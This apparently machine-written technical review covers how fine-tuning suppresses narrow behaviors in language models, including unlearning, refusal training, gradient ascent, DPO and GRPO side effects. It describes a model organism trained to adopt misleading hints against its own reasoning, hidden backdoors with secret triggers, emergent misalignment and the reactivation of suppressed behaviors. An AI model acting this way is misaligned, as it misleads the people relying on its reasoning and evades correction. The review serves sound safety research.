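# Suppressing Narrow Behaviors While Preserving Broad Competence in Language Models

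## What it means to change one behavior and keep the rest

Developers often find that a language model behaves as it should except for one specific thing. Training a new model from scratch would be far too expensive, so they train the existing one a little further, hoping to remove the unwanted behavior without changing anything else. Refusal training, backdoor removal and unlearning are all forms of this. It works well in some cases, but in many others it does too little or damages the model. Even when it succeeds, later training often undoes it.

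He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, deliberately trained a model to show a fault of this kind. Researchers call such a model a model organism. It answers multiple-choice exam questions reasonably well when the question stands alone. When a line above the question says that "a senior researcher at MIT" gives the answer as E, but the right answer is D, the model writes out reasoning that favors D, remarks on the hint, and settles on E. It did this on about 70% of the questions it otherwise got right.

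In this example, copying the hint is the target behavior, the behavior that training should remove or reduce. The hint is a trigger, a cue in the input that switches the behavior on. The retained distribution is every other input people might give the model, such as exam questions without hints or requests for a translation. On these inputs, the model should behave as it did before.

### How training changes a model

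A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The network first produces a score u for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(u_i) / (sum of exp(u_j) over all tokens j)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows how scores become probabilities, using a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which convert to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because the probabilities always sum to one, lowering one token's probability raises the total probability of the others.

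Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the model is. For language models this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. In the example, the loss is about 0.8 if the next word is "all" and about 2.5 if it is "that". A gradient step calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves the weights a short distance that way, set by the learning rate. Reversing the sign of the step raises the loss on the chosen text, which makes that text less likely. This is called gradient ascent. The broader term "negative gradient" covers any training step that lowers the probability of a given output.

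Supervised fine-tuning applies ordinary gradient steps to pairs of prompts and good responses. For the hint-copying model, He and colleagues used 1,000 questions with misleading hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the true answer. Reinforcement learning needs no example responses. The model generates its own answers, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. He and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model generates a group of answers to each question, four in this case. The true answer receives +1 and the answer planted in the hint receives −1. Answers that score below their group's average become less likely.

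Either kind of training can change all the weights or only a small addition to them. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a model with tens of billions of them (MBZUAI, *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning*, 2026). Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter beside them. It learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of the original weight matrix W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The adapter is active on every input, so a small adapter does not guarantee a small change in behavior.

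### The common objective

Most attempts to suppress a narrow behavior minimize some version of one formula:

total loss = (weight) × (loss on the target behavior) + (loss on the retain set)

The target term is low when the unwanted behavior is rare. Its simplest form is cross-entropy on examples of the behavior, with the sign reversed. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) compares Gradient Difference, which uses this form, with two other methods. Another form trains the model toward a replacement answer, such as a refusal, without directly penalizing the unwanted one.

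The retain term is low when the model still behaves properly elsewhere. Developers compute it on a retain set, a finite sample of the retained distribution. The term can be plain cross-entropy on good text or a measure of how far the model's probabilities have drifted from the original model's. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

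The weight on the target determines how much damage elsewhere a developer will accept for a given reduction in the target behavior. In their gradient-ascent runs, He and colleagues multiplied the retain term by 5, which is equivalent to giving the target a weight of one fifth.

The two-part formula is more than a convention. *EvoMU*, a system that searches automatically for unlearning losses, repeatedly found losses that combine a term suppressing the target with an explicit retain term protecting the rest. According to *EvoMU* (2026), most unlearning failures come from collateral damage rather than too little forgetting. Some methods still omit the retain term. Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work sometimes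 omits it, and He and colleagues set it to zero. Without the penalty, only the starting point and the short training run protect the rest of the model.

### Four problems of this form

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, someone asks how to embezzle money. The training data marks a refusal as the accepted reply and a reply that starts with fake expense reports as the rejected one. The model should still answer harmless requests, including those that sound alarming. When it refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, researchers call this over-refusal.

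A backdoor is a behavior an attacker hides in a model during training. A secret trigger switches it on, and without the trigger the model looks normal. Hint-copying has the same structure, except that He and colleagues knew the trigger and could write training examples around it. A defender facing a real backdoor often doesn't know the trigger, and so doesn't know what examples to write.

Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge, or the influence of particular training data, such as private facts or copyrighted books. The forget set is the set of examples whose content or influence should be removed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that produce a model matching one that was never trained on the data. Much of the research on language models uses it more loosely, for any training that stops a model from giving certain answers.

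Narrow fine-tuning adds a behavior instead of suppressing one. Following an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, He et al. fine-tuned a model on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the code contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting expired medications to a bored user. This result, called emergent misalignment, is an extreme case of spillover, where training on a target behavior changes behavior outside the target. Developers can cause the same kind of unintended change when they try to suppress a behavior.

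### Three differences between the target and the rest

Changing one behavior and keeping the rest are different kinds of goals. The target is a small set of behavior that developers can list and that training actively changes. Training only tries to preserve the model's other behaviors, which are so numerous that developers can only test a sample of them.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how small the target can be compared with everything the model should keep. The paper tries to make models forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which it breaks into 25 facts, while retaining every other fact they have learned. At that ratio, a change that spoils one in a thousand answers outside the target may still spoil more answers than the target contains.

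The target term, which changes the unwanted behavior, and the retain term, which preserves the rest, have different gradients at the start of training. The model is still identical to the original, so a retain term that measures drift is zero, and so is its gradient, while the target term is large. The first steps therefore follow the target term alone, and the retain term has an effect only after the model has drifted. Peleg and colleagues describe this pattern and find that it later reverses, with the retain term dominating once the target term has shrunk. They found that a fixed weight gave too little control over the balance, so they rescaled the target term throughout training. Another remedy is to use a retain term that also pushes the model to change. For a benchmark about invented authors, the search in *EvoMU* produced a loss that rewards the model for becoming more confident than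 the original on the answers it should keep.

Sampling is the hardest of the three to avoid, because a retain set protects only what resembles its contents. Peleg and colleagues asked models which letter repeats first in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L. After training in which "Challenger" occurred only in the forget set, five of the six methods they tried produced wrong answers or gibberish. The choice of sample also affected overall scores. The original model, a small version of Llama, answered 51% of the retain questions correctly. After Gradient Difference, the score was 24% with a simple training set and 45% with one that covered subjects close to the topic, questions of similar form and questions that shared the topic's vocabulary.

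Even the target is hard to specify completely, because a developer can list twenty-five facts to remove but not every way of asking about them. Someone also has to decide where the target ends. For example, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. A developer can settle such questions one by one, but can't do this for everything else the model does. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that reverses the task by keeping one specified domain and forgetting the rest, so the developer can write down what to protect.

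All this matters more because training can't change the target behavior alone. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradient ascent often fails because the data to forget and the data to keep are statistically dependent.

### Unstable and brittle

Training is unstable when a small change to a setting, such as the learning rate, the loss weight or the number of steps, can take it from having no effect to damaging the model. This makes a good result hard to reach. Training is brittle when it succeeds but further training easily undoes the result.

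Gradient ascent without a retain term is unstable. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that forgetting improved very briefly during training and then got worse, while the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero. A developer would have to stop training at the right moment, and there might not be one. *SALMUBench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in models that handle both images and text, tested two methods across a range of learning rates. One missed the forgetting target at every rate, though higher rates harmed general performance. The other, which used negative gradients, reached the target only when general knowledge fell well below the acceptable level.

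Brittleness can occur without any of this. When He and colleagues fine-tuned their larger hint-copying model on corrected answers, its copying rate fell to 5.9%, varying by less than a percentage point across three runs. They then trained the model on 2,000 examples of the old behavior, and the rate rose to 35.5%. The return of a suppressed behavior after further training is called reactivation.

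He and colleagues judge every method by three measures, which apply to all four problems. Immediate suppression is how rare the target behavior is right after training. Durability is how well the suppression survives further training, whether on examples of the old behavior or on unrelated material such as reasoning exercises. Preserved capability is how well the model still does everything else.

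Any one of these can mislead. On the smaller of the two models, gradient ascent cut hint-copying to 0.6%, the lowest rate of any method on that model. But the model also answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly, so it had stopped copying hints without going back to solving the problems. On the larger model, the same recipe left hint-copying at about 45%.

Measured immediate suppression also depends on the questions asked. Peleg and colleagues tested RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on examples it is meant to forget. With the simpler training set, direct questions brought out only 4% of the Challenger facts. Adding indirect questions and questions that gave the fact and asked for the event brought out all of them.

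Methods that suppress a target behavior equally well can differ in how much other capability they preserve. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a method that edits selected parts of the network suppressed hazardous knowledge to a similar degree as plain gradient ascent, but it kept 95.8% of general performance, compared with 87.4% for gradient ascent. These percentages cover only a sample of the model's other capabilities. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, warns that the tests in unlearning benchmarks may not match those a developer uses to decide whether a model is good enough.

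### Suppression and removal

Suppression makes a behavior rare in the model's output, whether or not the underlying ability remains. Removal eliminates the ability, so the model would have to relearn it from scratch. Outputs alone are poor evidence of removal. *SoK* notes that a model may fail to produce a supposedly forgotten answer and still assign it a high probability. An output inside the network can also become inactive while the feature behind it remains. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proposes a strict test for whether the feature remains, which requires both reactivating the output and showing that it distinguishes inputs that contain the feature from inputs that do not.

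Lee and colleagues tested whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned a skill removes that skill. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. By any test of its outputs on such text, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. All three models had produced nearly the same outputs before fine-tuning, so the bilingual model's head start must have come from what was left in its original weights. The researchers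 found the same pattern when they trained a model to forget multiplication and division.

The speed of relearning is therefore a better sign of removal than any score taken right after training. But removal is not always the right goal. Developers may well want to remove knowledge of how to make a weapon. A model copies hints, however, because it can use information in its prompt, and developers want to keep that ability. They need lasting suppression of hint-copying instead.

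## Why pushing a probability down has side effects

The most direct way to make an output rarer is to train against it with a negative gradient. The probability it loses goes to other outputs. Most training objectives don't specify which ones, but the softmax function partly determines this.

### What one step does

Take a single input and the scores u that the model gives to the possible next tokens. Researchers usually call these scores logits. The log-probability of a token y is

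log p(y) = u_y − log(sum of exp(u_j) over all tokens j)

Raising u_y raises log p(y) at a rate of 1 − p(y). Raising the score of any other token j lowers log p(y) at a rate of p(j), because it makes the sum larger. A gradient step of size s that lowers log p(y) does both things at once:

change in u_y = −s × (1 − p(y))

change in u_j = +s × p(j), for every other token j

A step that raises log p(y) makes the same changes with the signs reversed.

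Because of the factor 1 − p(y), an upward push fades as p(y) nears one, so training slows down by itself. A downward push continues at almost full strength even when p(y) is near zero and the model has practically stopped producing the output. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a method for preference training, gives the total change to all the scores, ignoring signs, as 2(1 − p(y)) for a step of size one. An upward push on a token at 99% therefore moves the scores by 0.02 in total, while a downward push on a token at 1% moves them by 1.98.

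Reinforcement learning uses the same update, multiplied by how far an answer's score was above or below average. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that limited numerical precision made this gradient wrong for 30 to 40% of tokens, all of which the model already gave a high probability. The errors had little effect because the gradients on such tokens are tiny.

Suppose four tokens, A to D, have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. The table shows how these probabilities change after a step with s = 1 applied directly to the scores.

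| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| After pushing D down | 0.687 | 0.254 | 0.054 | 0.005 |
| After pushing A up | 0.739 | 0.184 | 0.061 | 0.016 |
| After pushing A down | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.095 | 0.022 |

Pushing D down changes the scores of A, B, C and D by +0.60, +0.30, +0.08 and −0.98. D's probability falls by 1.5 percentage points, but A's rises by 8.7. Most of A's gain comes from B and C, which the step did not target. Their scores rose, but a token gains probability only if its score rises by more than roughly the probability-weighted average change, which is about 0.44 here. Only A's score rose by more than that. A second identical step brings the probabilities to about 0.779, 0.187, 0.033 and 0.001, so A gains another nine points even though D's probability was already below half a point.

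Pushing A up also takes probability from the other tokens, but the next upward push will be weaker because 1 − p(A) has dropped from 0.40 to 0.26. Pushing A down is benign because when the target is the most likely token, every alternative gains probability. The side effects of a negative gradient therefore depend heavily on how unlikely its target already is.

In practice, training changes scores only indirectly, by changing weights. If it changes only the last layer, the scores for that input move exactly as in the table, with s equal to the learning rate times the squared length of the vector that represents the input inside the network. Training the whole network also changes that vector, so the scores can move differently from the table.

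### The squeezing effect

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland described this pattern in 2024 and named it the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) analyzes it for a model in which only the last layer changes. In this setting, the target always becomes less likely and the most likely other output always becomes more likely. Among the remaining outputs, likely ones tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect tends to be stronger when a few outputs already hold most of the probability, which is common in pretrained models, and stronger still when the target was unlikely to begin with.

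The squeeze comes from the half of the gradient that raises scores, because it raises the most likely token's score the most. *SPS* (2026) attributes the squeeze to the normalization in the softmax, but normalization alone would not produce it. If a step lowered only D's score, the probabilities of A, B and C would all grow by the same factor.

Much of the evidence comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is

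loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected))])

Here p_ref is the probability under a reference model, usually the model before DPO. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that the developer sets. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens. It can fall even if the preferred answer doesn't become more likely, because the gap also widens when both answers become less likely and the rejected one does so faster.

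For a pair of single-token answers, the preferred token's score rises by s and the rejected token's falls by s. The p(j) terms cancel, so no other score changes. Ren explains why the squeeze returns with longer answers. Once two answers diverge, the model predicts each later token from a different context, and the terms no longer cancel. Upward pushes on varied good answers then spread probability over many continuations, while downward pushes keep adding probability to whichever output already dominates. Ren checked this on a toy model with 16 tokens and random training sequences. Upward pushes alone flattened its distributions, and adding downward pushes of equal strength made them more peaked.

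The same thing happened in language models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. After prolonged DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers, and unrelated responses that never appeared in training had all become less likely. The probability had moved to the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position, which may not be a sensible sentence. Ren links this to the familiar tendency of such models to start repeating the same phrases.

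### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and showed that it can happen even with one-token answers and a single training prompt. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model replied with one token to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt, repeating this with ten different prompts.

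When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over the ten runs, while tokens including "Yes" gained. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Some of the displacement was harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to other spellings of "yes".

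DPO can make the preferred token less likely because it changes h, the vector that represents the prompt. Softmax arithmetic alone predicts that the preferred token in a one-token pair will gain probability. A token's score is the inner product of h with that token's unembedding vector. DPO moves h in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which raises the score of any token whose unembedding points the same way. As a simplified picture, suppose the unembeddings lie on a line from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. "No" minus "Never" is +0.5, so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h toward the affirmative end. This lowers the score of "Never" most, lowers "No" somewhat and raises "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" still widens, which reduces the loss.

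For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the model's internal vectors along each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. The derivation assumes the vectors can be adjusted freely, which is not true in real models, but its prediction held in training runs on groups of 512 pairs. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. Similarity in wording between the two answers barely predicted the loss.

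Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to increase refusals in two models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request. For more than 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so training mostly pushed down the probability of one refusal in favor of another. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on test requests.

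### Later findings in preference training and reinforcement learning

Follow-up work has found the same effects in more settings, though unevenly. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, ran DPO on four models. On one dataset, the log-probability of preferred answers fell by 11.90 in Pythia-410M and by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B, but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On another dataset, it rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. Qwen1.5-7B and LLaMA-7B are about the same size but behaved quite differently, so size alone does not determine whether squeezing occurs. None of the models in these DPO experiments had more than about eight billion parameters, so the effects remain untested in the largest current models.

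In models that handle images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traced squeezing to "easy negatives", pairs the model already separates well. DPO shrinks the gradient on such pairs, but often not enough to stop the rejected answer from dominating the update.

Group-based reinforcement learning can have a similar side effect. GRPO penalizes every token of a wrong answer equally, including the tokens that were right. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested how this affects correct answers. For each math question, they started from the original model, sampled eight answers, made one update and measured how the likelihood of the correct answers changed. Some correct answers barely gained likelihood and others lost it, which the researchers call lazy likelihood displacement. When they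 left out the negative gradients, many of these answers gained several times as much. The affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. The hint-copying model from the previous section would face the same risk, because penalizing its whole answer also penalizes the sound reasoning before the final line.

The damage can build up over a training run. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studied models that call tools. As correct answers lost probability, the models produced more low-confidence responses, the gradients grew, and training eventually collapsed.

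Deng and colleagues found that removing negative gradients altogether lowered average performance by 1.3% on one model. They instead reduced the penalty on tokens in wrong answers whose internal representations were most similar to those in correct answers, which improved math results in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *ResRL* (2026) similarly weights updates from wrong answers by how much their internal representations overlap with those of correct answers.

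Negative gradients can even work well alone. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 math problems only to make its own wrong answers less likely. This raised its chance of solving a problem at least once in k tries, for k up to 256, and its outputs stayed nearly as varied as before. Training only on right answers helped on the first try, but beyond eight tries the model did worse than before training.

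Two features of this setup probably kept the side effects small. The model had just generated the wrong answers itself, so most of their tokens were likely, as in the table's example of pushing A down. The loss also lowers p(y) instead of log p(y), which multiplies every score change by p(y), so a token at 2% gets a fiftieth of the push it would get with log p(y). *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same formula but concludes that less likely but valid lines of reasoning gradually disappear, because the likeliest alternative gains most. The outcome seems to depend on which answers the model already makes likely, and Zhu and colleagues started from models that were strong at math.

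Suppressing a common behavior does relatively little harm at first, but as training makes the behavior rare, each further push does more. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this because there is less to penalize as the model stops generating the behavior. Gradient ascent on a fixed set of examples keeps pushing the behavior's probability down even after it has become rare.

### Making the push fade

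The obvious repair is to weaken the push as the target becomes rare. *Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO) does this by taking the DPO loss and dropping the preferred answer. The resulting gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

W = 2 × p(y)^β / (p(y)^β + p_ref(y)^β)

W starts at 1 and shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model. When an answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, W is 0.18 with β = 1 and 0.89 with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

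For a simple logistic model, the paper proves that gradient ascent drifts from the starting weights in proportion to the number of steps. NPO drifts only in proportion to the logarithm of that number, so it becomes very slow but never quite stops. The difference shows up on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent stopped improving at the sixth step, while NPO leveled off and stayed there. When it had to forget 10%, only NPO with a retain term made the model forget the authors to a meaningful degree and keep most of its general performance.

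The weight shortens each example's step without changing its direction, so NPO has little control over where the probability goes. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the consequence in a model that originally answered a TOFU question by saying that an author typically writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO reduced the probability of that exact answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then replied, "She mainly writes in English." After gradient ascent, the model answered another question by repeating the word "always", which received perfect forgetting scores.

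Li and colleagues respond by also suppressing the model's most likely answers, since those tend to be paraphrases. This improved forgetting on several benchmarks. It also applies a negative gradient to more outputs, so it relies even more on whatever protects the retained distribution.

Mouiche and Bahi apply the fading idea to DPO. They multiply the rejected answer's term by a gate

g = σ(α × (q − τ))

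where q is the typical probability of a token in the rejected answer, τ is a threshold and α sets how sharply the gate closes. With their settings of τ = 0.10 and α = 50, the gate is nearly open for likely answers and falls to about 0.7% for extremely unlikely ones. A variant sets q from the answer's least likely tokens and never closes below about 44%.

On Pythia-410M, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.90 and of unrelated ones by 27.55. With the gate, preferred answers gained 1.17 and unrelated ones lost only 1.42. Preferred answers gained in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Gating also reduced the gap between preferred and rejected answers from 14.45 to 8.48, though much of the larger gap had come from the collapse itself. Cal-DPO, an existing method that pulls the gap toward a fixed target, had a similar effect without gating, with a change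 of +1.03 for preferred answers and −3.02 for unrelated ones. Mouiche and Bahi did not test how gating affects the balance between safety and helpfulness, and the best threshold varies between models.

Ren's repair makes the rejected answers more likely before DPO begins, by fine-tuning the model on both answers in each pair. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers over the standard model's 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. In Mouiche and Bahi's tests on Pythia-410M, however, the probability of preferred answers fell as much with this repair as without it. The repair is also awkward for suppression, because it first trains the model to produce the output that the developer wants to remove.

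### Choosing different pairs, or avoiding ascent

Fading weights and gates do little about similarity between the answers. Razin and colleagues address it by filtering the data. In the refusal experiment, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Filtering still worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. A developer therefore has to discard most of the data or collect pairs that differ more. The filter also can't be used when the task supplies only unwanted outputs, as in gradient ascent, because it compares the two answers in a pair.

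Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, avoid the downward push altogether. They train a copy of the model to memorize the forget set even better, using ordinary gradient descent, with a KL penalty that keeps its answers on the retain set unchanged. Then they move the original weights the opposite way:

new weights = original + α × (original − memorizing)

The upward push on the probability weakens as the copy nears perfect memorization, so the training run cannot diverge. The developer then picks the size of the reverse step, α, and can try several values without retraining. The method assumes that the model responds roughly linearly to small weight changes, so that reversing the changes made during learning causes forgetting.

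The forgetting score on TOFU comes from a statistical test of whether the model's outputs match those of a model retrained without the forget set. The retrained model scores 1, and a score above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting. The best version of the method scored 0.068, just above that threshold, compared with 0.014 for gradient ascent and 0.007 for NPO. It also reproduced the retained answers almost as well as the original model, with an overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.90 for gradient ascent. The comparison with NPO is somewhat unfair, because Huang and colleagues define NPO without a retain term, while their own method has one.

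The size of the reverse step, α, also needs tuning. In the basic version, raising α from 0.5 to 4 improved the forgetting score from 0.015 to 0.063. Raising it to 8 cut the score to 0.032 and reduced the overlap on retained answers from 0.97 to 0.90, about the same as with gradient ascent.

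## Overlap between the target behavior and the rest

Training a model to give one answer less often also changes its answers to other prompts, because they all depend on the same weights. For example, a training step that changes the model's response to an exam question with a misleading hint will usually change its response to the same question without the hint, even if a developer sees the two as separate cases.

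### One step, two losses

Suppose training takes one small step to lower the loss on example A. The gradient g_A is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss on A rises as that weight rises. With learning rate s, the step changes the weights by −s × g_A. The loss on another example B then changes by approximately

change in loss on B = −s × (g_A · g_B)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training on A also improves B if the inner product is positive, and makes B worse if it is negative. B is unaffected only when the inner product is zero, either because the two examples depend on different weights or because their effects cancel out. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, uses a similar formula for how training on one prompt changes the model's predictions on another.

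Two terms of a training objective conflict when the inner product of their gradients is negative. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the forget-set loss, so the two terms conflict when the ordinary gradients on the forget set, g_f, and on the retain set, g_r, have a positive inner product. Forgetting therefore hurts the retained examples when learning the forget set would have helped them.

For example, a model with two weights might have g_f = (3, 4) and g_r = (4, 3), whose inner product is 24. An ascent step with s = 0.01 raises the forget loss by 0.25, as intended, but also raises the retain loss by 0.24.

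### When damage is unavoidable

Conflict means the plain ascent step does damage, but a different step may not. In the example, moving the weights in the direction (−0.84, 1.12), perpendicular to g_r, leaves the retain loss roughly unchanged. The forget loss still rises, but only 28% as much as it would under plain ascent over the same distance.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out when no harmless step exists. Suppose the weights can move at most a distance R in one step, and the developer wants the forget loss to rise by at least Q. If that rise is possible at all, it must increase the retain loss exactly when

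g_r · g_f > |g_r| × √(|g_f|² − Q²/R²)

where |g| is the length of a gradient. In the example, this happens once the developer asks for more than 28% of the largest possible rise. A model may therefore be able to forget slowly without damage but not quickly.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They began with a forget set drawn from a single class and replaced a growing share of it with images from every class. The inner product rose with the share replaced, with correlations of about 0.99. At 75% replacement, none of the existing methods they compared made meaningful progress on one objective without hurting the other. At 100%, even their own method, which calculates the least harmful step, damaged the retained images.

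In a language model trained on a version of TOFU, the inner product was about 50% larger when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget set. In the image experiments, the conflict grew during unlearning, so a single measurement beforehand would understate it. The formula is also reliable only for short steps. In the language model, a version of the method designed to protect the retain set slightly harmed performance on that set, and lowering the learning rate fixed this.

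A low measured conflict between forgetting and retaining can also be misleading. *KUDA* (2026) recorded the angle between the forget and retain gradients while training language models to forget hazardous knowledge. Under the paper's own method, the angle stayed around 90 degrees, which means almost no conflict. But the retain set was general text unrelated to the hazardous material, so the angle gives little information about conflict with legitimate knowledge close to the target.

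### Why gradient ascent fails on similar data

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues studied unlearning in the strict sense, where the goal is to match a model retrained without the forget set. They first considered a forget set chosen at random from the training data. The retrained model has never seen these examples, so they are no different from new test examples. The paper proves that

P(|test accuracy − forget accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2 × n × ε²)

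where n is the number of forgotten examples and both accuracies are those of the retrained model. With 500 forgotten examples, the chance of a gap of ten percentage points or more is below 1 in 10,000. With only ten examples, the bound is above one and rules out nothing.

A model that has properly unlearned a random set of examples should still do well on them. In Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, a model retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10 classified 94.6% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 94.3% of the test images. Gradient ascent keeps raising the loss on the forget set, even after accuracy falls to the retrained model's level. Pushing accuracy on a large random set well below test accuracy makes the model worse at the task itself.

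The lemma applies less directly to suppressing a behavior. A developer who wants a model to stop copying hints wants its answers to hinted questions to change, and those questions are not a random sample of its inputs. The same risk remains to the extent that the target behavior resembles the model's other behavior.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues ran gradient ascent on CIFAR-10 with nine forget sets of 10 to 500 images. Three sets were random. The other six contained images that stood out along the first or second main pattern in calculations of how strongly each training image influences predictions on the others. They tried 35 combinations of settings for plain gradient ascent and 48 for descent-ascent, which adds ordinary training on the retain set. For each combination, they trained 100 models and compared their predictions with those of 100 retrained models.

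Most runs either left the model close to the original or broke it. On highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On random images, some gradient ascent runs made the model forget more but significantly damaged it. Descent-ascent sometimes worked on images from the second pattern, but forgetting 0.2% of the data took about a quarter as much compute as retraining.

Some gradient ascent runs seemed to succeed at unlearning ten random images. Repeating this in practice would require knowing the right learning rate and when to stop, which the researchers could determine only by comparing the results with retrained models. A developer who already had a retrained model wouldn't need to unlearn anything. There may also be no single stopping point, since the model forgets different images at different speeds. The researchers also warn that picking the best of many runs after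 seeing the final scores can make gradient ascent look successful.

### A case with an exact solution

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analyzed logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature, to separate the effect of overlap from the complexity of neural networks. They replaced its usual loss with an exponential one, which is easier to solve. They also assumed that the examples fall into groups that share no features, and that a feature always points toward the correct label when it is present. A ridge penalty of strength λ keeps the weights small.

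Suppose there are 900 retained examples and 100 to forget, and that 100 of the retained examples and 5 of the others share one feature. With λ = 0.1, the weight w on that feature settles where

0.1 × w = c × e^(−w)

The number c measures how strongly the examples pull the weight up:

- original model: c = 105/1,000 = 0.105
- retrained model: c = 100/900 = 0.111
- descent-ascent: c = 100/900 − 5/100 = 0.061

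The solution is w = W(c/λ), where W is the Lambert function, which satisfies W(z) × e^W(z) = z. This gives 0.585 for the original model, 0.606 for the retrained one and 0.407 for descent-ascent.

Retraining raises the weight because the feature is rarer in the forget set than in the retain set, so dropping the forget set makes the feature more common in the training data. Descent-ascent lowers the weight because it treats the five forgotten examples as evidence against the feature. It moves the weight the wrong way from the first step, so stopping early would only limit the error. By the end, the weight is more than nine times as far from the retrained value as it was in the original model.

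The result also depends heavily on how many of the 100 forgotten examples have the feature:

| Forgotten examples with the feature | Original | Retrained | Descent-ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.407 |
| 11 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.011 |
| 15 | 0.619 | 0.606 | falls without limit |

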